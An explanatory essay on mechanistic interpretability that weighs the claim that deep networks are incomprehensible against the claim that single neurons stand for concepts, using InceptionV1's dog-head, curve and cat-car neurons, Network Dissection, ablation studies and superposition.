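# Can deep neural networks be understood? The claim that they are incomprehensible and the claim that single neurons stand for concepts

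## The two claims and the terms they use

A deep neural network is a computer program built from many layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Programmers write the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the program does with a photograph or a sentence. The procedure finds these numbers through a long series of small corrections. Because nobody designed the inner workings, researchers have to find out afterwards how a trained network does what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this by examining the network's internal parts.

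Researchers have long disagreed about whether single neurons make sense to people. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which draws on thousands of hours spent studying neurons in image classifiers, reports that many researchers treated the existence of meaningful neurons as "an almost trivial fact", while many others were deeply sceptical and believed that the reported cases were mistakes. Some of the doubters held that image networks respond mainly to texture and local detail, as Geirhos and colleagues had argued in 2018 about networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Others accepted that some neurons can be understood but thought the rest were more important, or suspected that researchers had misread neurons that only looked understandable. Olah and colleagues also noticed that people had trouble stating their views because they lacked clear language for the difference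 between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

### What each claim can mean

The incomprehensibility claim is that people cannot understand trained deep networks, either in practice or in principle. In its mildest version, anyone with a copy of a network can see all its weights but cannot learn anything from the numbers alone. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the weights and all the intermediate results are visible, but "we just don't know what any of it means". But he called being able to see the numbers an enormous advantage that researchers still have to learn to use.

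A stronger version holds that nobody has yet understood a large network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, starts from the premise that people do not understand how neural networks work. It lists serious obstacles, including explanations that miss part of the mechanism and methods that scale poorly to large models, and calls them "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". Nanda is more pessimistic about the timing. In Wiblin's summary, he sees no path to deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level.

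The strongest version of the claim that deep neural networks are incomprehensible is that nobody could ever understand them. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, a blog post from 2025 or later, Gyges predicts that understanding will be impossible in some cases, arguing that a fully optimised system has no explanation smaller than itself.

The optimistic position is the concept-neuron claim, which holds that individual neurons can be identified with concepts that people recognise, such as "dog head". It too varies in strength, since it can cover some neurons, most or all. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) accepted the "some" version. They agreed that the study of single neurons had brought significant progress, but argued that neurons are often the wrong unit of description. Olah and colleagues (2020) supported the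 "most" version, writing that neurons are typically understandable, although in some cases the understandable unit is a combination of neurons. They rejected the "all" version because the same image classifier that contains a dog-head neuron also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A neuron can also be understandable without standing for a familiar concept. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond where an image has fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Nobody had predicted these neurons, but they are easy to describe once seen and seem to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it. A neuron could therefore match a concept in their sense without being understandable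 to people.

Most of these versions can be true together. Even the "all" version of the concept-neuron claim could be true if the raw weights are unreadable, because researchers learn what a neuron responds to by running the network on many inputs. Most neurons could also be legible even though nobody yet understands a large network, because a list of labels does not explain how the neurons work together. Gyges, who holds the most pessimistic view of the three, still grants that researchers can explain a very small number of the things language models do as precisely as one would explain a can opener. This is consistent with Gyges's prediction, which is about whole systems rather than their parts.

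The two claims contradict each other if "nobody ever could" applies to every part of a network, because one well-tested concept neuron would refute it. The claim that whole networks are incomprehensible conflicts with a different proposal by Olah and colleagues, that with enough effort researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, which are small sets of connected neurons or features. If that is right, a large network can be explained in parts, though the explanation is perhaps enormously long. It is unclear whether an explanation too long for anybody to hold in mind counts as understanding. Labelling every neuron would not settle this, since there might still be too many interactions between neurons to follow.

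### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, inputs of 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so it outputs 2. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so it outputs 0. The output is called the neuron's activation. An input excites the neuron if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

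A layer is a group of neurons that operate side by side and pass their outputs on to the next layer. Their activations, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. If a layer has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 5, its activation vector is (2, 0, 5). A direction is a fixed weighted combination of those neurons. A direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 for these activations. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on all the others. A description in the neuron basis uses only these single-neuron directions. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one neuron or in a direction that combines several.

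In a purely linear network, nothing would favor representing a concept with a single neuron over some other direction in activation space. One could describe the activations along any other set of axes, adjust the weights to match, and get identical outputs. ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Barez and colleagues say that a layer with ReLU has a privileged basis, meaning that its neuron axes differ from other directions in how the network computes. Black and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that this encourages independent features to line up with neurons, but they add that in many circumstances the features do not line up. The hypothesis gives some theoretical support to the claim that single neurons stand for concepts, but it does not predict how often the claim will hold.

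Many image classifiers use convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A "neuron" in such a network is a detector with a separate activation at each position, and the connection between two neurons is itself a grid of weights. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied most closely, a 5 × 5 grid links an early, crude curve detector to a better one in a later layer. The positive weights in the grid form a curve, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore responds when there is a piece of curve at each point along that line. These weights can be understood, but only by someone who already knows what the earlier neuron detects.

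### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models mostly use a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice, first through a component called attention and then through one called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the vector that enters the layer, then

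h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer's output is h′ + MLP(h′).

Each component only adds to the stream, so the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. Barez and colleagues stress that this is useful because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions. The equations leave out a rescaling step that most transformers contain.

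Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head calculates weights over the tokens it can draw on, then adds in information from them in proportion to those weights. In a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head could carry information about the tower to the last word, where the model has to produce "Paris".

The MLP treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream. The values that the nonlinear function produces are the activations of the MLP neurons, and there are usually many more neurons than entries in the residual stream. One row of the first matrix determines what a neuron responds to, and one column of the second determines what it adds when it is active. MLP neurons are the units that correspond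 most closely to the neurons of an image classifier. There is less reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to stand for concepts, because no nonlinear function acts on each entry separately as ReLU does on each neuron. A concept in the residual stream may therefore lie along any direction.

### Ablation, steering and the weakness of correlation

The easiest way to label a neuron is to run the network on thousands of inputs and look at the ones that produce the highest activations. This yields a correlation, which can mislead because concepts occur together. Photographs of dogs contain fur, so a neuron that detects fur texture will be active for most of the same pictures as a neuron that detects dogs. Olah and colleagues give a similar example, in which a fur detector and a dog-body detector could correlate highly but still differ in an important way. A neuron may also carry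 information about a concept without affecting the network's answer, because later layers never use that information.

Barez and colleagues therefore also ask for causal evidence. In their example, a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing that activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

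In ablation, researchers set a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measure what the network can no longer do. Barez and colleagues express the drop in performance as a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and 20% after researchers ablate a group of neurons, the score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random groups of the same size for comparison, since removing almost any neurons may reduce performance, and checking unrelated tasks to see whether the effect is specific. They also describe the opposite test, for sufficiency, in which researchers replace all activations outside the chosen group with reference values and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The two tests can disagree, because a group that is sufficient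 for a task may look unnecessary if another part of the network does the same job.

In steering, researchers raise or lower an activation and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, which Gyges recounts. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in their language model Claude that was active when the model discussed the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at a high value, the model brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense to do so. The feature was learned and was not one of the model's own neurons, so the result supports the idea that networks have legible parts more than it supports the claim that single neurons stand for concepts.

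A steering result obtained far outside the normal range of activations may be weak evidence of what a unit does in ordinary use. Black and colleagues scaled up the activations in one layer of an image classifier that was processing a picture of a cougar. This left the direction of the activation vector unchanged, but the classifier's answer became "cheetah". Scaling can push neurons in later layers across their thresholds, which changes what those layers compute.

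A successful intervention does not single out one explanation either. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda gives the example of an experiment in which David Bau's research group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, as though the new fact had replaced the old one. Later work found that the model also answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Nanda thinks the edit had added a new association strong enough to drown out the old one, which was still there. The original experiment did show that the intervention changed the model's answers in a structured way, but it could not show whether the old association had been replaced or was still present.

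### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a similar argument about the brain much earlier. According to *The discovery of the growth cone*, a historical article from 2015, Waldeyer-Hartz formally stated the neuron doctrine in 1891. It made the individual nerve cell the structural and functional unit of nervous tissue. Black and colleagues describe the research programme that grew from it, which tries to understand a nervous system by finding out what single neurons respond to and what part they play in larger circuits. Its extreme form is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969, and treats the idea as a failure, partly because nobody settled whether such a cell would respond to one particular grandmother or to grandmothers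 in general. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, reported something that looked rather like such a cell. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. Of 993 units, some of them single cells and some small groups that the equipment could not separate, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied views of a particular person, building, animal or object. One unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other pictures in the session. Another responded to Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing and as a written name. But eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly did not conclude that single neurons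 code uniquely for one thing, since a half-hour session covers only a tiny portion of the possible pictures. The Aniston cell also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to the 2021 review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. All of this evidence was correlational. Nanda points out that it is easy to rerun an artificial network under identical conditions with one neuron altered, which nobody can do with a human brain.

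### Four questions for every case

Studies of artificial networks differ so much in scope that a verdict of "understood" or "not understood" is of little use without stating what the researchers tried to explain, which might be a single neuron, one task or an entire network. Researchers who explain one neuron have no direct evidence about the whole network, and they may fail to explain the whole network even if some of its parts can be understood.

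The units of the explanation matter just as much. If an account in terms of directions or learned features holds up, it counts against the incomprehensibility claim. But it doesn't support the concept-neuron claim, and may even weaken it, because the researchers had to abandon single neurons to produce the account.

Explanations of what a neuron stands for can be tested in different ways. Top-ranking examples show a correlation, while ablation and steering give evidence of cause. It is harder to make an explanation fit after the fact when it has to predict results on inputs that weren't used to form it than when it only has to account for inputs already seen.

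The last question is how much the explanation leaves out. Barez and colleagues treat this as a separate quality, completeness, and one of their measures is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that an explanation fails to reproduce. Ablation does not measure completeness, because a neuron can be indispensable to a behaviour even when most of the computation behind that behaviour happens elsewhere in the network.

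## A neuron that detects dog heads

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. The training labels give the breed but no information about heads. Yet Olah and colleagues found a neuron in the middle of the network that responds to a dog's head whichever way the dog is facing, which they call a pose-invariant dog-head detector. It is one of roughly 10,000 neurons, but it became a leading early example for the claim that single neurons stand for concepts because several kinds of evidence supported it: an artificial image, real photographs, and the weights that produce the response.

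### Building an image to excite one neuron

Feature visualisation, also known as activation maximisation, avoids the misleading correlations in real photographs by building an image from random noise. The researchers freeze the network's weights, run the network on the noise and read off the chosen neuron's activation. They then compute the gradient, which measures how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the activation. They adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat the process hundreds or thousands of times. Training uses the same calculation, but changes the weights instead of the images.

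Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)],

where x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation, and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, known as the regulariser. Each step is then

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x,

where ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the step. Suppose the activation rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in one pixel and falls by 1 for each unit in another. With ε₁ = 0.1 and no penalty, the step adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second.

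Without the penalty, the search tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. A common penalty is total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) obtained a similar effect in *Feature Visualization* by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at random before each of 2,560 steps. This prevents patterns that work only at one exact position from building up.

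The method gives causal evidence because the search changes the image to increase the neuron's activation. Many photographs of dogs also show a lawn, but there is no reason for a lawn to appear in the optimised image unless it excites the neuron. The method does not test how the neuron affects the rest of the network. The regulariser also shapes the image. Some researchers use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This produces the most realistic images, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear which parts came from the neuron and which from the second network.

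The optimised image for the dog-head neuron has recognisable parts, but their geometry is impossible for a real dog. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides on the same research, Olah asks how one could know that neuron 4b:409 doesn't just detect snouts, or some fur texture found only on heads. He answers that the optimised image combines snout, eyes and fur in an overall arrangement that is closer to a head than to any one of its parts.

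Real photographs can show whether the neuron also responds to a second, unrelated kind of object that the optimised image does not show. Olah and colleagues report that the photographs that excite the neuron agree with the optimised image, and they consider the two together "already quite a strong argument". They also describe using a 3D model to render dog heads from different angles. They do not give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for the neuron, and the sceptics' objections depend largely on such figures.

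### Separate pathways for left and right

The weights leading to the neuron show how the network produces this response. Olah and colleagues traced the circuit across four layers. For three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, so a left-facing head excites the left-facing neurons and suppresses the right-facing ones. The pose-invariant neuron then receives positive weights from both pathways, so it responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

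The grids of weights in this circuit also encode position. Some neurons in the pathways respond to a head with a neck, and their weights are excitatory only where the head is on the correct side. At the final step, the excitatory regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, which lets the snouts meet at the same point.

The network could have detected most dogs by adding up eyes, fur and snout wherever they occurred. Instead, the circuit separates left from right and depends on the position of the head, which makes it harder to defend the objection that the neuron responds to a jumble of dog-like texture. The account is still incomplete, because Olah and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the head also influence the later neurons through more direct routes, and they do not report how much of the activation comes from each pathway.

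They planned to test their account by editing the weights. Olah reports in his slides that one such edit, removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks, caused the network to misclassify animals that face right, which is the kind of specific error their account predicts. The slides contain no error rates. The edit also removed a neuron in one of the pathways, so it doesn't show what the network would lose without the pose-invariant neuron.

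### The seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues made their most careful case about a simpler group of neurons, which respond to curves at particular orientations. They gave seven arguments, which they presented as a general toolkit for testing other neurons, but they used only some of them when discussing the dog-head neuron.

| Argument | Evidence for the curve detectors | Use for the dog-head neuron |
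|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimised images reliably contain curves | Yes |
| Dataset examples | Strongly exciting photographs contain curves at the expected orientation | Yes |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite the neurons; straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly | In part: rendered 3D heads, without reported figures |
| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, one neuron's response fades and the next one's begins | Not reported |
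| Feature implementation | The incoming weights form a readable method for detecting curves | Yes: the left and right pathways |
| Feature use | Later neurons for circles and spirals draw on the curve detectors | Not reported |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand imitate the original neurons | Not reported |

The last argument is the hardest to make, because replacements built from a mistaken account of how the neurons work would probably not work. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested the artificial curve neurons on drawn curves and found that they approximated the original neurons across a range of sizes and orientations.

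Some of the evidence is awkward even for this group, which is the best studied. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379, which is active in about 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. When the neuron responded strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. Simple drawings of curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. But strong responses are rare, and the neuron was weakly active or silent for most of the images he labelled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and left out the usual graph of hits against false alarms for that reason.

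They preferred to weight each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, since large activations affect later layers more. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. They attribute the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve may shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" therefore describes the neuron's main function quite well, but it can't be used to predict the neuron's activation precisely on every image.

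### The cat neuron and Network Dissection

Reports of concept neurons go back well before 2020. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), presented at a conference in 2012, described the most famous one, the "cat neuron". Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, largely by having it learn to reconstruct the frames. They then tested every neuron as a cat detector on 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, counting an image as a cat whenever its activation passed a threshold.

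The best neuron classified 74.8% of the images correctly. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, so the neuron eliminated a little over a quarter of that strategy's errors. Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and its threshold by their performance on the test images, which inflates the result, but the best neuron in an untrained copy of the network, chosen the same way, reached only 66.0%. Training without cat labels had therefore produced a neuron that was somewhat selective for cats, though still a poor cat detector. A neuron for human faces did better, at 81.7%. When Le and colleagues removed images with detectable faces from the training set, the best score for faces fell to 72.5%, so much of that neuron's selectivity came from the faces in the training images.

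Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the search for striking examples with a scoring rule that they could apply to every neuron. They assembled images in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They then compared the region above the threshold with the region marked for each concept, using a ratio called intersection over union:

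IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one region.

The neuron received the label of its best-matching concept if the ratio was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a neuron is active over 100 pixels, a dog covers 100 pixels, and the two regions share 8, they cover 192 pixels in total. The ratio is then 8/192, or about 0.042, and the neuron counts as a dog detector. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. They also had human raters check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for neurons that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

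The same study contains some of the best evidence that neurons are special directions. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of that last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation lost no information, but the rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors. If every direction were equally meaningful, the number should have stayed about the same. *Feature Visualization* also reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons.

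A neuron's match with a concept is only a correlation, so Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, also tested the effect of removing neurons (ablation). They studied a network that recognises types of scene, and looked in a layer of 512 neurons for those that mattered most to the category "ski resort". The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting these four to zero cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, but barely changed accuracy over all scene types. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%.

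They ran a similar test on a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 neurons that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%, measured over 10,000 generated images. The buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had stood. Activating 20 "door" neurons added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky. These results are good causal evidence that the labels mean something, but they are about groups of neurons. Nobody removed the trees by switching off one neuron, and even removing 20 eliminated only about half of the tree pixels. In a network that generates kitchens, a neuron that matched windows was often inactive when the network drew a large window, which suggests that other neurons can also produce windows.

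### Texture detectors that look like object detectors

Olah's earlier work included a case that supports his worry about snouts and fur. An image optimised to excite a different neuron in InceptionV1, unit 143 of the layer mixed4a, showed two eyes and the curved outline of the top of a dog's head. On its own, this image suggested that the neuron detected dog heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had curves going the other way, but they shared the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the neuron were consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

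The example supports the sceptics' suspicion that some reported object detectors are texture detectors. It also shows that researchers can catch the mistake by using more varied images and looking at the photographs. The circuit is a further check on the pose-invariant neuron, because the circuit's weights depend on where the parts of the head are.

These checks leave a deeper version of the objection unanswered. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that the same region of an image fits many descriptions. Where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Network Dissection can also only match neurons to concepts on its list, so the best match may still be wrong. Räz suggests combining several methods and using artificial images that fit one description but not its rivals. Cammarata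 and colleagues did something similar with drawn curves and angles, but the dog-head neuron has the least evidence from this kind of test.

### Hit rates and false alarms

The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly reveal little about how it responds to other photographs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on more than 5,000 neurons in AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One measure, precision, is the share of the 60 images that activate the neuron most strongly that belong to a single category. Earlier researchers had called a neuron an object detector if this share exceeded 75%. If 50 of the top 60 images are lamps, the neuron's precision is 83%, but in a collection with 1,000 lamps it may fail to distinguish the other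 950 from everything else.

A second measure compares the average activation for the neuron's favourite category, μ(A), with its average for all other images, μ(not A):

selectivity = (μ(A) − μ(not A)) ÷ (μ(A) + μ(not A)).

If a neuron's average activation is 2 for its top category and 0.2 for the others, its selectivity is 1.8/2.2, or about 0.82, which looks high. But with 1,000 categories of equal size, the other 999 together produce about a hundred times as much activation as the top one.

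Gale and colleagues recommend measures that count every image. The hit rate is the share of a category's images that activate the neuron above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The neurons that looked most selective by the older measures had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates, or both. Gale and colleagues found the same for neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) that others had described as object detectors. They concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

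The dispute is partly about which measure to use. Bau and colleagues used one neuron of their scene classifier to pick out ImageNet's two aeroplane categories and reported a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections. If the two rates are equal, the neuron also exceeds the threshold on 14.4% of the other images. Aeroplanes make up only two of the 1,000 categories, so only about one in 85 of the images above the threshold would then come from those two. The neuron carries a good deal of information about aeroplanes, even though most of the images that activate it show something else.

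Defenders of the dog-head neuron can also object that Gale and colleagues scored neurons against the network's output categories. A perfect dog-head neuron would respond to about a hundred breeds, so it would have poor precision for any one of them. This objection explains low precision better than low informedness. For a single breed, such a neuron would have a hit rate near 100% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%, from the other 99 breeds, so its informedness would still be about 0.9. A low hit rate needs another explanation, such as photographs in which the head is out of view. The simplest way to settle whether this neuron detects dog heads would be to count its hits and misses on photographs with the heads marked.

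### Whether the network needs selective neurons

If single neurons stand for concepts and the network relies on those concepts, removing a selective neuron should do more damage than removing an unselective one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found no such pattern. In networks that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity for a category and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In ImageNet networks, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

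Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) answered in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A neuron can be essential to one category in a thousand and hardly affect the average. When they measured accuracy category by category, some neurons mattered a great deal to particular categories, more than random directions did. The ski-resort experiment follows the same reasoning. But *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that many selective neurons were unimportant even by this measure, so the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the largest accuracy loss from removing it, for any one category, was only about 0.22 in magnitude.

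A neuron's selectivity for one output category is also only a rough measure of whether it matches a concept, because one concept can help to identify many categories. Snow helps to identify ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths, and a dog's head helps to identify every breed. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons that best matched concepts were important to many categories, while neurons important to only one category, or to none, were harder to interpret. The results of Morcos and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a network recognises each category through its own dedicated neuron, but weaker evidence against neurons for shared parts such as heads.

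Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that single-neuron ablation has a limitation that affects both sides. It shows what happens when a trained network loses a neuron it had come to depend on, but not whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they report that reducing selectivity this way made networks more robust to naturally corrupted images. Networks may thus contain concept neurons without needing them to work well, so finding such neurons in one network doesn't guarantee finding them in another.

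### How far to trust the optimised images

Nguyen and colleagues note that feature visualisation may show only one of a neuron's several triggers, because searches from different starting points often converge on similar images. An image optimised for one neuron can also excite others in the same layer just as strongly, as with the output neurons for two kinds of antelope, the hartebeest and the impala. Räz adds that the regulariser may itself introduce features into the image. Geirhos and colleagues later constructed networks whose optimised images have nothing to do with how the neurons respond to ordinary photographs.

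A network rigged to produce misleading optimised images does not show that InceptionV1's images are misleading in the same way. Comparing the optimised image with real photographs should reveal such a mismatch, and for the dog-head neuron the two agree. The criticism does weaken any claim based only on an optimised image, including the claim that such an image establishes what a neuron does in everyday use.

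### What researchers concluded afterwards

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben reviewed the evidence and concluded that networks may learn human concepts but do not store them in single units. If "store" means that one neuron holds the whole concept and no others share in it, the experiments support him, since trees and windows survive the loss of their best-matching neurons. His conclusion applies less readily to the weaker claim that some neurons respond mainly to a recognisable concept and affect the output accordingly, which the rotation experiment and the ski-resort ablations both support. Räz takes a similar middle position. He accepts that networks learn meaningful relations between concepts, notes that representations are often spread over many neurons and even several layers, and considers the field "still quite far" from understanding how networks work inside.

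*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a more recent candidate, a neuron that responds to Spider-Man. Goh and colleagues found it in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and compared such neurons to the Halle Berry cell in the human brain. Feucht finds the comparison a little strange, because matching images to captions pushes a model towards high-level meanings, and because the brain cells are disputed. Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the original brain study, has since come to doubt that line of work.

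Olah reported in his slides that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. He added that no human being yet understood any non-trivial network. Some of the remaining neurons had not been examined, and others could not be given a single label. Even among the network's dog detectors, several also carried part of its representation of cars.

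## A neuron that responds to cats and cars

InceptionV1 also contains the best-known counterexample to the claim that every neuron stands for one concept. Neuron 4e:55, later in the network than the dog-head neuron, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and one that responds to only one thing monosemantic. The dog-head neuron is not polysemantic, since left-facing and right-facing heads are two views of the same object.

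Black and colleagues trace the observation of mixed neurons to 2016 work by Nguyen and colleagues, which included an example of a neuron with unrelated triggers. A year later, in *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and concluded that "neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues that found similar neurons in another image classifier, ResNet50. One responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. A third responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The round dials on clocks and combination locks may explain part of that mixture, but they don't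 explain the birds.

Neuron 4e:55 seems to respond to cats and cars themselves rather than to some overlooked property they share. AISafety.info, an educational website, uses sleekness as an example. If the neuron detected sleekness, images optimised to excite it should sometimes contain other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets, but they contain only cats and cars. Olah and colleagues add that the images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Whiskers would not help to excite a detector of some shared shape or gloss.

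The test can't rule out a shared property that people would fail to recognise. Somebody who had never heard of entropy might see an entropy detector respond to a warming gas and to two gases mixing, and conclude that it detected two unrelated things. This is a reasonable worry about polysemantic neurons in general, but a weak one about 4e:55, because its optimised images contain specific parts of two familiar objects.

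### One weight, twenty-five connections

Olah and colleagues could still describe each thing that excites the neuron, but it is harder to explain how such neurons work together. Suppose that a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings. The single weight between them affects 25 pairs of meanings, and researchers cannot tell from its value which pairs matter. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron might exist because cat faces help the network to recognise Persian cats. The same weight would also raise the later neuron's activation for every car seen from the front, and other weights would have to cancel that mistake. Ten such neurons in one layer and ten in the next are connected by 100 weights, which affect 2,500 pairs of meanings.

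The dog-head circuit did not have this problem. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the early circuit analyses were possible only because they involved weights between neurons that were not polysemantic. Success with those circuits is therefore a poor guide to how easily researchers could explain the rest of the network.

### Cars among the dog detectors

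A different neuron in InceptionV1, in a layer called mixed4c, suggests where such mixtures come from. Olah and colleagues found that it detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the weights spread this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, where they had expected another car detector.

Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They think the mixing is "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them. They suggest that sharing neurons frees others for different uses. Later layers can still tell a car from a dog if each activates a different combination of the dog neurons and the two rarely appear in the same place.

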